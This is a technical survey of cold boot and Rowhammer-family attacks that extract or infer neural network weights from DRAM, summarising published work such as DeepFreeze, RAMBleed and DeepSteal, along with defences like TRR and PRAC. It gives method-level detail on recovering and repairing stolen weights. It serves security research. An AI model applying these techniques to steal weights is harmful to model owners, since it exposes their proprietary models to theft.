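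In a block of true cells, which decay from 1 to 0, a recovered 1 is almost certainly correct, but a recovered 0 may originally have been a 1. Halderman and colleagues also found that cells decay in nearly the same order each time, even at a different temperature. An attacker who keeps the module can therefore fill it with known data, watch it decay and learn which recovered bits are likely to be wrong. This method can misjudge some cells because they switch unpredictably between long and short retention times. Liu and colleagues found that the retention time of some cells changed by more than a factor of four.

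### What cooling does

Heat speeds up leakage exponentially. Liu and colleagues measured the effect between 50 and 70 °C and found that a rise of 10 °C shortened retention by 39% in typical cells and by 47% in the most sensitive. Leaving out a constant term in their fit, the rule for a typical cell is

retention time when chilled = retention time when warm × e^(0.05 × temperature drop in °C).

A typical cell that keeps its bit for 3 seconds at 20 °C should keep it for about 100 seconds at −50 °C, because cooling it by 70 degrees multiplies the retention time by e^(0.05 × 70), or about 33. For the most sensitive cells, where the coefficient is 0.0625 instead of 0.05, the bit would last about four minutes. At 85 °C, the typical cell would lose the bit in little more than a tenth of a second. The estimates for −50 °C are rough because that temperature is far outside the range that Liu and colleagues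 measured.

### The 2008 experiments

Halderman and colleagues measured the decay in six PCs dating from 1999 to 2007. They filled the memory with a random pattern, left it without refresh for a set time and counted the wrong bits. Half the bits in fully decayed memory match the pattern by chance, so an error rate of 50% means that no data remains.

At operating temperatures between about 25 and 44 °C, the machine whose memory decayed fastest lost all its data about 2.5 seconds after power was cut, while the oldest machine still had some of its data after a minute. Errors were rare at first, then accumulated quickly. Newer memory tended to decay sooner, which the researchers attributed to its denser cells.

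They then cooled the chips in four of the machines to about −50 °C with the refrigerant from an ordinary can of air duster:

| Memory | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 60 seconds | 41% | none |
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
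| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

In a more extreme test, a module from the oldest machine spent an hour in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C. Afterwards, only 0.17% of the bits in the test region were wrong.

Cooling has to last only until power returns. The memory controller then resumes refreshing the cells, which preserves the surviving bits and any errors while the attacker copies them. Halderman and colleagues either restarted the machine into a small copying program, briefly cut the power before starting that program, or moved the chilled module to a second computer. Cutting the power prevents the operating system from erasing secrets as it shuts down, and moving the module also avoids any clearing by the original machine at start-up. Most of the machines overwrote only a few megabytes of memory when they started, but some, mainly those that supported error-correcting memory,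 cleared all of it.

Halderman and colleagues sought disk encryption keys and defeated several widely used products, including BitLocker and FileVault. Encryption programs usually store the key along with a longer set of values calculated from it. The researchers could use these values to reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed. Neural network weights have no such extra values, so a thief has to use them with their errors or repair the model in some other way.

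### Scrambled memory

Processors that use DDR3 and DDR4 commonly scramble data before writing it to memory. The memory controller inverts each bit of a block where a pseudo-random key has a 1, and repeats the operation when it reads the block back. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues explain in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* that engineers introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise, since long runs of identical bits cause uneven currents on the memory bus. Intel later described it as a way to protect the memory's contents too.

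Scrambling barely affects how fast the bits decay, but it changes how the decay alters a weight. When a true cell drops from 1 to 0, the descrambled bit flips in either direction, depending on the key, so floating-point weights lose the partial protection they get from one-way leakage.

Scrambling has hidden data poorly. Intel's DDR3 scrambler used just 16 keys per memory channel, and after a restart the whole memory looked as though it had been scrambled with a single key. In *Lest we forget: Cold-boot attacks on scrambled DDR3 memory*, Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) completely reversed DDR3 scrambling using at most 128 bytes of known content, then reduced this to 50 bytes.

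Intel's sixth-generation Core processors, which use DDR4, scramble data with 4,096 keys per channel. Yitbarek and colleagues found these keys in the copied memory. Memory contains many blocks of zeros, and a scrambled block of zeros is identical to its key. The keys also have an internal pattern that distinguishes them from other data, so the researchers needed less than 16 MB of the copy to find them all. They then moved a chilled module between two computers and recovered the key to an encrypted disk. If the whole memory had been encrypted with a strong cipher instead of scrambled, they could not have read the data.

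Newer DDR3 and DDR4 modules lose data faster than older ones after power is cut. Yitbarek and colleagues tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules, which lost a significant part of their data within 3 seconds at normal temperatures. At about −25 °C, the modules kept 90 to 99% of their charges during a transfer of roughly 5 seconds. The team expects cold boot attacks to remain possible because manufacturers cannot make the capacitors much smaller without sacrificing reliability or refreshing them far more often.

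According to *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) by the firmware company 3mdeb, an attacker who doesn't cool the memory is unlikely to get useful data from most DDR4 and DDR5 modules more than 10 seconds after shutdown, but one module required a two-minute wait. 3mdeb found no practical difference between the two generations.

An attacker can also gain time by keeping the module powered while moving it to another machine. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues attached an external power supply to DDR4 laptop modules and moved them at 25 °C. The best results for each module ranged from 12% to 76% of the data recovered. If the 76% refers to individual bits, an 8-bit weight would have only about a one-in-nine chance of arriving intact. Jiang and colleagues raised the rate to 94% on one module by storing the data only in positions they knew would survive,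 which a thief cannot do with someone else's weights.

### Soldered and stacked chips

In many laptops and most embedded devices, the manufacturer solders the DRAM chips to the board, so there is no module to remove. Yitbarek and colleagues thought this would slow an attacker but not stop the attack, because the attacker could still desolder the chips or boot the machine from an external drive.

Ang Cui and Yuanzhe Wu of Red Balloon Security built a robot that pulls memory chips off the board of a running device and transfers them to a separate reader. According to their 2023 Recon talk, *Ice Ice Baby*, the robot holds the chips at −50 °C. A controller often spreads each word of data over several chips, so the robot has to remove them all during the same processor instruction, or the pieces will not match. It works with DDR1, DDR2 and DDR3 memory, and its parts cost less than $1,000.

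A DRAM chip stacked on top of the processor is even harder to remove. The Raspberry Pi Model B+, a small, cheap computer, has its 512 MB of DRAM mounted this way. In *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, Won and Bhasin left the DRAM in place and booted the board from their own storage card. The start-up code cleared the processor's SRAM cache but not the DRAM.

The researchers cooled the chip to −30 °C and counted the bits that changed during a very short power cut. Out of about 4.2 billion 1s, 11,373 became 0s, an error rate of 0.00027%. When they filled the memory with 0s, only 375 bits changed. Reading all of the memory took about four minutes, but the chip had to stay cold only while they swapped the cards.

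Recovery depended heavily on temperature. At −20 °C, 99% of a test image survived one second without power, but only 85.5% survived ten seconds. At −10 °C, recovery was almost as poor as without cooling.

Cold boot attacks still appear in security research on household devices. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) lists them among the techniques a short-term tenant or repair visitor could use to extract secrets from smart-home equipment.

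### DeepFreeze: stealing a model from an accelerator's host

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) carried out the first cold boot attack on an edge accelerator setup, targeting the same Raspberry Pi. The accelerator was Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a host computer and runs neural networks for it. The attack did not touch the memory inside the stick. *DeepFreeze* calls the Raspberry Pi's memory SRAM, but it is the stacked DRAM that Won and Bhasin describe.

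The host's memory is a good target because the whole model passes through it. OpenVINO, Intel's software for the stick, stores a model in two files, one for the architecture and one for the weights. The owner can encrypt both on the storage card, but the host has to decrypt them before loading the model onto the stick. Won and colleagues chilled the host while the stick was running a model, then restarted the host from their own card and copied its DRAM. Their equipment cost less than $10, compared with $1,000 to more than $100,000 for the other physical attacks on models that they reviewed.

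The copy was a long string of bits in which they had to find the model:

1. They located the architecture by its text labels, which mark the beginning and end of the description and of each layer. A syntax checker and a dictionary corrected the misspelt labels.
2. The architecture gave the number of weights. The team then looked for a run of that many 32-bit numbers that did not form valid text, of which at least 90% lay between −5 and 5.
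3. They corrected implausible weights. They halved any weight outside that range until it fell inside, and doubled any weight smaller than 0.00001 in magnitude until it no longer was.

The last step undoes much of the damage from exponent errors. If an error turns a weight of 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷, repeated halving brings it down to 3.2, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms the rest of the network. The step cannot detect a wrong sign or a small error in the fraction, because the weight still looks plausible.

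Won and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on each of six small image classifiers. They recovered the architecture every time, and 0.04% of the recovered weights contained errors. Accuracy fell by at most 0.5% of its original value, so a model with 80% accuracy would lose no more than 0.4 percentage points. In some cases the errors improved accuracy slightly.

The error figures in *DeepFreeze* do not quite agree. The paper gives the same bit decay rates as Won and Bhasin, 0.00027% for 1s and far less for 0s. If half the bits in a 32-bit weight are 1s, those rates would damage about 0.0045% of the weights, but the paper reports 0.04%, about nine times as many. The higher figure matches a separate test in which 99.96% of the memory's contents survived at −30 °C. At either rate, the recovered copy of the weights would be usable.

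In five attacks under the same conditions, mostly the same bits were wrong, as the fixed order of decay would suggest, so taking a majority vote among the copies did not reduce the errors.

The stolen models were close enough to the originals to help with other attacks. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it. In tests with one classifier, 97.66% of the adversarial examples worked on both the original and the copy. Recreating training data from the stolen weights was much less successful. The original model recognised some of the generated samples well and others not at all, depending on where the errors were.

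### Repairing a badly damaged copy

The good results required −30 °C. At −20 °C, Won and colleagues recovered 99% of the memory's contents, and at −10 °C only 62%. To see what a less careful attacker would get, they applied error rates from the older cold boot literature to the models, turning 1% of 1s into 0s and 0.1% of 0s into 1s. At those rates, about one 32-bit weight in six has at least one wrong bit. Accuracy fell by as much as 70%, even after implausible weights were corrected.

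They repaired these copies by knowledge distillation, training each damaged copy (the student) to imitate the outputs of the victim's intact model (the teacher). They first set implausible weights to zero, then trained each copy on a set of images until its output probabilities matched the original's. In a second version, they skipped a random selection of weight updates at each step, which makes it harder for a copy to memorise a small set of images.

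The images need no labels and do not have to come from the original training data. When the team used handwritten letters to repair a model that recognised handwritten digits, its accuracy came within about 3.4% of the original in every test. Classifiers of ordinary colour photographs were harder to repair. With 10,000 images from a different collection, the second version reduced the accuracy loss to between 3% and 8%. With half as many images, the worst model was still 13.6% below the original, so the paper's claim that repair reduces the loss to under 10% does not always hold.

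The damaged weights were still useful for restoring a network's accuracy. Won and colleagues trained one of the networks from scratch on a tenth of the original training images, and its accuracy was 34% below the original's. They reduced the gap to 3.6% by starting from the damaged copy and using distillation with the same number of images.

The team also tried three larger classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They assumed the owner had started from a public model, so only the last layers needed repair. With 50,000 images from the original training set, or a separate collection of unlabelled images, the repaired models came within 3 to 10% of the original accuracy.

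Repairing the stolen model takes more access than stealing it, because the thief needs the original model's output probabilities for thousands of images and so has to keep the device or be able to query it later. If the device returned only its top answer, the thief would have much less information to use for the repair.

### GPUs and high-bandwidth memory

There appears to be no published cold boot attack on GDDR or HBM, and no later cold boot attack that takes a model from the DRAM of an edge AI device. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes another way to steal weights from edge GPUs. Its attack recovers them from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano with a probe near the chip while it computes, without reading the memory.

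GDDR and HBM are types of DRAM, so their cells must also decay after a power cut. An attacker would have difficulty reaching them before the data is lost, because manufacturers solder GDDR chips in place and a robot cannot lift an HBM stack out of the processor's package. The Raspberry Pi attacks avoided this problem by leaving the memory in place, but they depended on start-up code that the attacker could replace and that did not clear the DRAM. On a GPU, the attacker would need similar control over the device's own firmware or driver.

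A GPU is also harder to chill because it may be drawing hundreds of watts when the attack begins. By the formula above, a typical cell at 85 °C would lose its bit about 26 times as fast as at 20 °C.

Error correction could help or hinder an attacker. Computers usually overwrite memory that has error-correcting codes with a known pattern before using it, to avoid false error reports, so 3mdeb could recover nothing useful from such memory. If the data survived start-up, the code would repair some of the decay, as Halderman and colleagues pointed out. Some DRAM chips correct one wrong bit in each block of 128. If 0.04% of the bits had decayed at random, about one block in 700 would have more errors than the code could fix.

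For now, an attacker may find it easier to target the host computer, as Won and colleagues did. GPU servers and edge devices with accelerators often load their weights through ordinary DRAM. Unencrypted weights there are exposed to attacks that already work on DDR memory, whatever type of memory the accelerator uses.

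## How DRAM rows disturb one another, and how that reveals stored bits

A program running on a machine can exploit read disturbance without the physical access that a cold boot attack requires. Each time the memory controller activates a row of DRAM, it slightly disturbs cells in other rows, and after enough activations some of those cells flip. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to write. Whether a cell flips also depends on the bits stored next to it, so a program can infer data it has no permission to read, including a neural network's weights, from which cells flip.

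### Why activating a row moves charge in its neighbours

DRAM cells come in pairs that share a small island of silicon and one contact to their bitline, but each cell has its own wordline. Two other wordlines run very close to each cell. One belongs to its partner, and the other passes through the insulating trench on the cell's far side to reach cells elsewhere in its own row. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) summarises what computer simulations of this structure predict.

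The partner's wordline disturbs the victim cell through traps, which are tiny defects where the wordline's insulation meets the silicon. Electrons fill the traps while the wordline is on. When it switches off, the traps release the electrons, and some drift into the victim cell's capacitor. Their negative charge lowers the voltage of a full cell, so a 1 in a true cell gradually turns into a 0.

The passing wordline has the opposite effect. While it is on, its positive voltage pulls electrons away from the victim's capacitor. This raises the voltage of an empty cell and pushes a 0 towards 1.

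Wordlines also affect each other directly through coupling, or crosstalk. When the voltage on one wordline rises sharply, the voltage on the next one rises a little too. This opens the access transistors in the victim row very slightly, letting some charge escape to the bitlines. *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities* (Orosa, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2021) lists crosstalk alongside electron injection as a cause of flips.

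The disturbance is strongest when the victim row lies between two aggressor rows that the attacker activates alternately, which is called double-sided Rowhammer. In the simulations, this alternation means that the traps near the partner's wordline release their electrons while the passing wordline is on, and its electric field draws them towards the victim.

A refresh restores a disturbed cell's original charge if it comes before the charge crosses the halfway point between the levels for 0 and 1. After that, the refresh writes the wrong value at full strength.

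### Rows that stay open

RowPress keeps the aggressor row open, so it needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer. Olgun, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* that one activation is enough in extreme cases.

There is no sharp boundary between the two. Orosa and colleagues left each aggressor row open about four and a half times as long as the minimum, which reduced the number of activations needed for a first bit flip by 28 to 40%, depending on the manufacturer. They suggest that keeping a row open longer injects more electrons, and that this outweighs the reduction in crosstalk from switching less often. Leaving the rows closed for longer between activations made flips rarer.

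RowPress also flips different cells than RowHammer does, and mostly in one direction. Luo, Yüksel and colleagues tested 84 DDR4 chips in *An Experimental Characterization of Combined RowHammer and RowPress Read Disturbance* (2024). In the Samsung and SK Hynix chips, most flips were from 0 to 1 when rows stayed open briefly, but almost all were from 1 to 0 when rows stayed open long enough. Most of the Micron chips showed the reverse, probably because Micron arranges true cells and anti-cells differently.

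The team also combined the two methods by pressing one aggressor row and hammering the other. The first flip came up to 46.1% sooner than when they pressed both rows. This suggests that most of the effect of pressing comes from one of the two rows, so keeping the other open mainly adds time.

### Disturbance along the bitlines

Rowhammer and RowPress affect only a few rows near the aggressor row. In 2025, *ColumnDisturb* reported a disturbance that spreads much further, along the bitlines. When a row opens, the sense amplifiers drive every bitline in its subarray to zero or to the full supply voltage, which disturbs the closed cells on the same bitlines. Adjacent subarrays share half of their bitlines, so one aggressor row can disturb three subarrays, or up to 3,072 rows in the chips tested.

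A full cell leaks fastest when its bitline is at zero volts, because the voltage difference between them is then greatest. To test this, the researchers varied the average voltage on the bitlines, which they calculated as

average voltage = (time open × voltage of the aggressor's bit + time closed × half the supply voltage) ÷ total time.

Over 16 seconds without refresh, lowering the average bitline voltage from the supply voltage to zero multiplied the number of flipped cells by 1.65 in SK Hynix chips, 7.5 in Samsung chips and 26 in Micron chips. An aggressor row full of 1s did much less harm, and in the Micron chips it caused fewer flips than leaving the memory idle, because idle bitlines rest at half the supply voltage. The researchers suspect that the extra charge leaks through the access transistor, the insulation between capacitor and bitline, or both.

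All 216 DDR4 chips in the study were vulnerable, but in nearly all of them, bits flipped only when refresh paused for longer than a normal computer allows. The exception was a Micron module in which at least four cells flipped after 63.6 milliseconds at 85 °C, just inside the 64-millisecond refresh window. These cells were 374 to 446 rows from the aggressor. Without disturbance, cells in that module kept their bits for at least 512 milliseconds. Cells in newer chips tended to flip sooner than those in older chips of the same make and capacity, by a factor of up to five.

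| Effect | What the aggressor row does | Where bits flip | Direction in true cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Opens and closes many times | Nearby rows | Both |
| RowPress | Stays open for long periods | Nearby rows | Nearly all 1 to 0 |
| ColumnDisturb | Either | Up to three subarrays | Only 1 to 0 |

### Where the simulations and the measurements disagree

Luo and colleagues' 2025 study compared the simulations with measurements on 96 DDR4 chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The chips contradicted three predictions:

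| Test | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Double-sided Rowhammer | Only flips from 1 to 0 | Both directions, in every victim row |
| Double-sided Rowhammer | Flips from 1 to 0 are easier to cause | The first flip from 0 to 1 took 24.7% fewer activations on average |
| RowPress from one side | Both directions | All flips but one were from 1 to 0 |

Flips from 1 to 0 became more common with further hammering, and at the highest number of activations tested, they were about twice as common as flips from 0 to 1. The cells that fail first may therefore fail for a different reason from the majority.

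Luo and colleagues offer two main explanations. The simulations may omit important leakage paths, since they usually model one trap and a few isolated cells, without the manufacturing differences found across a real row. Alternatively, researchers may be wrong about which cells are true cells, which they identify by stopping refresh and assuming that only full cells lose their bits. If that assumption is false for some modern chips, a recorded flip from 0 to 1 might really be a full cell losing its charge. The team also mentions that a sense amplifier that favours one value could skew the counts.

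On the chips tested, Rowhammer flipped bits most easily from 0 to 1, the direction that does the most damage to floating-point weights. RowPress and ColumnDisturb rarely or never cause such flips in true cells, although this makes no difference if the memory is scrambled.

### How many activations it takes

The activation threshold is the smallest number of aggressor activations that flips at least one bit in a victim row before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues, who first measured it systematically in 2014, found a threshold of 139,000 in DDR3 memory. Orosa and colleagues report that by 2020 researchers had measured thresholds of 25,000 in DDR4 chips with their built-in defences on, and 9,600 in LPDDR4 chips with the defences off. LPDDR4 is a low-power type of DRAM used in phones and other small devices. *ColumnKeeper* gives 4,800 for 2020, which appears to be the same LPDDR4 result with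 each pair of activations counted as one.

A bank of DRAM needs about 50 nanoseconds between activations of different rows. At that rate, 139,000 activations take 7 milliseconds and 9,600 take about half a millisecond. An attacker who needs only 9,600 now has time for more than a hundred attempts within one 64-millisecond refresh window. In the example cell from the first section, about 31,000 electrons separate a readable bit from an unreadable one, so each of the 9,600 activations would have to move only about three electrons.

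Luo and colleagues' 2025 measurements include more recent chips:

| Chip | Year made | Average activations of each aggressor before the first flip from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 8 Gb | 2016 | 43,840 |
| Samsung, 8 Gb | 2021 | 15,398 |
| Samsung, 8 Gb | 2023 | 9,684 |
| SK Hynix, 16 Gb | 2021 | 18,042 |
| Samsung, 16 Gb | 2024 | 11,355 |
| Micron, 8 Gb | 2024 | 44,468 |

These numbers are averages over many rows, so the weakest rows flip sooner. They also count activations per aggressor row, so the total is twice as high. They are not directly comparable with the earlier minimums, but they show that the decline has been uneven. The Micron chip from 2024 was about as resistant as the Samsung chip from 2016.

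DDR5 is harder to assess than DDR4 because no available test equipment controls it as precisely. In *DejaVu*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that DDR4 and DDR5 have fundamentally the same arrangement of cells, and they expect DDR4 results to apply to DDR5.

The threshold also varies within a chip. Orosa and colleagues tested 248 DDR4 and 24 DDR3 chips and found that the weakest 5% of rows had about half the threshold of the rest. Temperature affects each cell differently. Depending on the manufacturer, between 10 and 30% of the vulnerable cells flipped at every temperature tested from 50 to 90 °C, while others flipped only within a range of 5 °C. Heating increased the number of flips in chips from three manufacturers but reduced it in those from the fourth. The team suspects that each cell has a temperature at which its traps do the most damage, and that this temperature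 varies widely across a chip.

The stored data also affects how many bits flip. Orosa and colleagues tried seven patterns of 0s and 1s on each module to find the one that caused the most flips. *DejaVu* then showed that even overwritten data can have an effect. In 112 DDR4 chips, rows that had held the opposite data just before the current data flipped after about 3% fewer activations on average, and 28% fewer in the worst case. Writing the same data twice raised the number of activations needed by a similar average amount.

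Luo and colleagues first suspected that the second write did not have enough time to fill or empty the capacitors completely. But the effect persisted until they gave the write more than 400 times the standard time, so they think changes in the traps also contribute.

A manufacturer that tests each row once, with one pattern at one temperature, can therefore easily overestimate how many activations are safe.

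### Target row refresh

Most DDR4 chips use target row refresh (TRR) against Rowhammer. The chip checks for rows that the controller activates unusually often and uses some of the regular refresh commands to refresh their neighbours early. This stops simple double-sided Rowhammer, in which the attacker activates two rows far more often than the others.

The difficulty is tracking enough rows. A bank can perform about 1.28 million activations in a 64-millisecond window. At the 2014 threshold, two aggressors would need about 70,000 activations each, so at most 18 rows could reach that count in one window. At a threshold of 9,600, each aggressor would need only 4,800, and as many as 266 rows could reach that count. To catch every aggressor, a tracker would need an entry for each of those rows.

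Manufacturers keep the details of TRR secret, but the trackers in real chips have limited room and often check only a sample of activations. An attacker can exploit this by activating many rows in an irregular pattern, so that the tracker records decoy rows and misses the aggressors.

Attacks have nevertheless become harder on recent computers, more because of the processors than because of TRR. *ρHammer* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that established methods failed completely on two recent generations of Intel desktop processors, even with DDR4 memory. The memory controllers assign addresses to banks in a more complicated way, and the processors did not send requests fast enough or in the intended order. With a faster type of memory request and better control over the order, the team caused 2,291 flips per minute on a 14th-generation Intel processor. The failure of older methods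 on these machines was therefore poor evidence that the memory itself had become safe.

Refresh management, a newer feature described by Orosa and colleagues, gives the chip more time to refresh potential victim rows, which it must still identify. The memory controller counts the activations in each bank and pauses when the count reaches a limit.

### Counting every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC), introduced in a 2024 update to the DDR5 standard, removes that guesswork by giving every row its own counter. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert, and the memory controller gives the chip time to refresh the rows next to the aggressor. Decoy rows no longer help an attacker, because rows do not compete for space in a small tracker.

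With PRAC, the chip has to update a counter each time it activates a row, which takes time and extra circuitry. Lower thresholds trigger more alerts, and each alert delays other memory requests. A program that times its own requests could in principle detect these delays and use them to learn something about what other programs are doing. A software update cannot add PRAC to older modules.

PRAC also works only if its limit is below the true threshold of the weakest row under the worst conditions. Luo and colleagues simulated defences including PRAC with thresholds lowered by 20% as a margin against the effect of earlier data. The margin slowed the system by 6.3% on average. It would not have covered the worst row they measured, whose threshold fell by 28%.

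ColumnDisturb is a more basic problem for PRAC because the damage depends on the total number of activations in a subarray. An attacker could spread a million activations over the subarray's 1,024 rows without activating any row more than about 1,000 times. To prevent the damage, PRAC would have to send an alert after only 1,000 activations of any row and then refresh about 3,000 rows.

*ColumnKeeper* proposes counting activations by subarray instead. Each subarray has one counter for its odd bitlines and one for its even bitlines, since activations in an adjacent subarray affect only half of them. When either counter reaches its limit, one row in the subarray is refreshed, in rotation, so that every row is refreshed in time.

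In simulations with a threshold of about a million activations, roughly that of the worst module known today, this slowed single-core programs by 0.15%. At a threshold of 128,000, the slowdown was 1.7%. At that threshold, refreshing all the memory more often would have slowed the system by more than half and used six times as much DRAM energy.

### Reading bits through their neighbours

A full cell is most likely to lose its charge when the cells directly above and below it are empty, and usually keeps its bit when they are full. A likely reason is that each aggressor row drives the bitline to the value of its own bit, and a full cell leaks more when the bitline is at zero.

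In *RAMBleed*, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues turned this dependence into a way of reading memory. The attacker looks through their own memory for a true cell that flips, then arranges for copies of the victim's secret to sit in the rows above and below it. The flippable cell is set to 1. There are two possible outcomes:

| Secret bit | Bits above, in and below the attacker's cell | After hammering |
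|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | The cell usually flips |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | The cell usually keeps its 1 |

The attacker does not need permission to access the secret. On the test computer, a DRAM row held two 4 KB pages, so the secret could share a row with one of the attacker's pages. Accessing that page activated the whole row, including the secret. The attacker then checked whether their own cell had flipped. Only the attacker's own bits flip in this attack, whereas Rowhammer normally damages someone else's data.

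Kwong and colleagues read 3 to 4 bits per second with 90% accuracy on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. Most errors came from secret 0s that failed to cause a flip. Accuracy fell to 74% when the secret was on only one side of the cell.

They then attacked OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, and recovered the 2,048-bit RSA key that a server uses to prove its identity. Finding enough suitable cells took 34 hours. Reading 4,200 bits, or 68% of the key material, took almost four more hours at 0.31 bits per second, and 82% of those bits were correct. An RSA key is stored as several mathematically related numbers, and the researchers used those relations to correct the errors and fill in the gaps in about three minutes on a laptop.

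Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent the attack. SECDED memory repairs a single flipped bit before the program sees it, but on the server Kwong and colleagues tested, the repair slowed the read enough for the attacker to tell that a bit had flipped. TechBeacon reports that the team read bits from this memory with 73% accuracy at 0.64 bits per second.

This is fast enough to read a cryptographic key but not a neural network. The 8-bit version of ResNet-18 in the next attack has 11 million weights, or 88 million bits. Even at 3 to 4 bits per second, reading them all would take eight to eleven months.

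### DeepSteal: training a copy from partly stolen weights

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) made the method faster and then trained a substitute for the stolen model from an incomplete set of bits. The victim server ran 8-bit image classifiers on an Intel desktop processor with DDR3 memory and no accelerator. The attacker ran an ordinary program on the same machine, knew the model's architecture and had about 8% of the labelled training images, but could not see the model's outputs.

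RAMBleed needs two copies of the secret, one on each side of the flippable cell. OpenSSH makes a new copy of its key for each connection, but machine learning software usually stores the weights only once. Rakin and colleagues therefore put the weights on one side and known data on the other. If the attacker's cell can flip from 0 to 1 and the known bit is 1, a flip means the weight bit is probably also 1.

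Each weak cell reveals only the bit beside it, so the attack had to keep moving the weights to read more of them. In every round, it filled most of the computer's memory, which forced the operating system to move the weights to disk. The attack then freed selected pages next to weak cells, and the operating system loaded the weights into those pages when the server next needed them. The attack could read bits from thousands of rows in a single round. Because the attacker knew how the software arranges weights in memory, they could work out which weight each bit belonged to.

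After 4,000 rounds that prioritized the top bit of each weight, the attack had recovered 92% of the top bits and 68% of the others, or about 71% of the model's weight bits overall. It recovered about 70 bits per second on average. The paper gives the total time as 10.4 days, or 17.3 days without prioritizing the top bits, but its times for the separate steps add up to slightly more, about 12.6 and 18.9 days.

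The top bit gives a weight's sign, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. For example, a weight of 13 is stored as 00001101. If the attacker knows only that the first bit is 0, the weight lies between 0 and 127. The second bit narrows the range to 0–63, and the third to 0–31. A low bit on its own doesn't narrow the range, so the researchers discarded any bit for which a higher one was missing.

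They then trained the substitute on the attacker's images with an extra term in the loss:

loss = error on the images + λ × distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges

Here λ sets how strongly the stolen bits guide the training. Fully recovered weights stayed fixed, partly recovered weights had to stay within their ranges, and the others could take any value. The researchers then removed both the extra term and the range limits for a final round of training.

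The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Model | Original | Substitute without stolen bits | With top bits only | With all usable bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 72.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.1% | 72.6% | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11 | 90.0% | 70.9% | 79.8% | 84.7% |

For the two ResNet models, the top bits alone, 11.5% of the total, closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the original and a substitute trained without stolen bits. The other bits made little difference for these models but helped more with VGG-11. The VGG-11 result is less certain because Rakin and colleagues measured how quickly bits leaked from ResNet-18 and used the same percentages for the other models, although VGG-11 has 12 times as many weights.

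The paper's abstract reports more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the ResNet substitutes, but the highest accuracy in the paper's results is 89.4%. The abstract's figure may refer to how often the substitute and the original gave the same answer, which was at most 90.6%.

Stealing only some of the bits helped much less. After 1,500 rounds, or 3.9 days, the ResNet-18 substitute reached 77.0% using the top bits, about four percentage points more than without any stolen bits.

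The benefit also depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, the stolen bits raised a substitute model's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the original model. On German traffic signs, a substitute trained without the stolen bits was already 98.7% accurate, so they could improve it only slightly.

Stolen bits were more useful for fooling the original model. Rakin and colleagues used the ResNet-18 substitute to create adversarial examples, and the original classified only about 2% of them correctly, compared with 63% of those created on a substitute trained without stolen bits. For the larger traffic-sign images, the stolen bits reduced the original's accuracy less, from 68% to 44%.

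DeepFreeze, the cold boot attack on a Raspberry Pi, read the memory in minutes and produced a much better copy than DeepSteal, but the attacker had to handle the device. DeepSteal works without physical access but takes more than a week of hammering. The model has to stay the same during that time, or the attacker gets a mixture of old and new bits. DeepSteal also relies on the operating system moving weights to disk, so a server that locks them in memory would block that step. Checksums on the weights would not detect DeepSteal, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

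The test memory was fairly weak, with flippable cells in 71% of its pages. Newer memory with TRR would make such sustained hammering harder. No later attack appears to have collected a network's weights in this way from DDR4, DDR5 or an accelerator's own memory. Rowhammer can also reveal how much power DRAM consumes, as Cohen, Tharayil and colleagues showed in *HammerScope* (2022).

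## Rowhammer on GPU and accelerator memory, with and without error correction

The Rowhammer attacks described so far flipped bits in the main memory of ordinary computers. A data-centre or workstation GPU has its own GDDR or HBM, which programs reach through a different memory system. The first published bit flips in an NVIDIA GPU's memory appeared in July 2025. A year later, researchers could cause tens of thousands of them on a single card and take over the host computer even with the GPU's error correction enabled.

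### Why GPU memory seemed safe

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) list several obstacles to Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in the same bank and in neighbouring rows, but NVIDIA keeps that mapping secret. GPU memory responds slowly, and GDDR6, the type in the cards they attacked, refreshes more often than a computer's main memory. GDDR6 chips also contain a secret form of target row refresh (TRR), which is hard to study without FPGA-based test equipment.

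The GPU's caches are another obstacle, because repeated requests can be served from them before they reach the DRAM. The GPU also merges some requests for nearby addresses to save bandwidth, so many requests for the same row may open it only once.

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the combined effect of these obstacles. A memory request takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with 60 on a CPU, and GDDR6 refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next request can therefore cause about 107,000 activations between refreshes. To get past TRR, it has to spread them over many decoy rows, which leaves fewer than 6,000 for each row. The weak cells in the study needed about 13,000 activations of a single aggressor row to flip.

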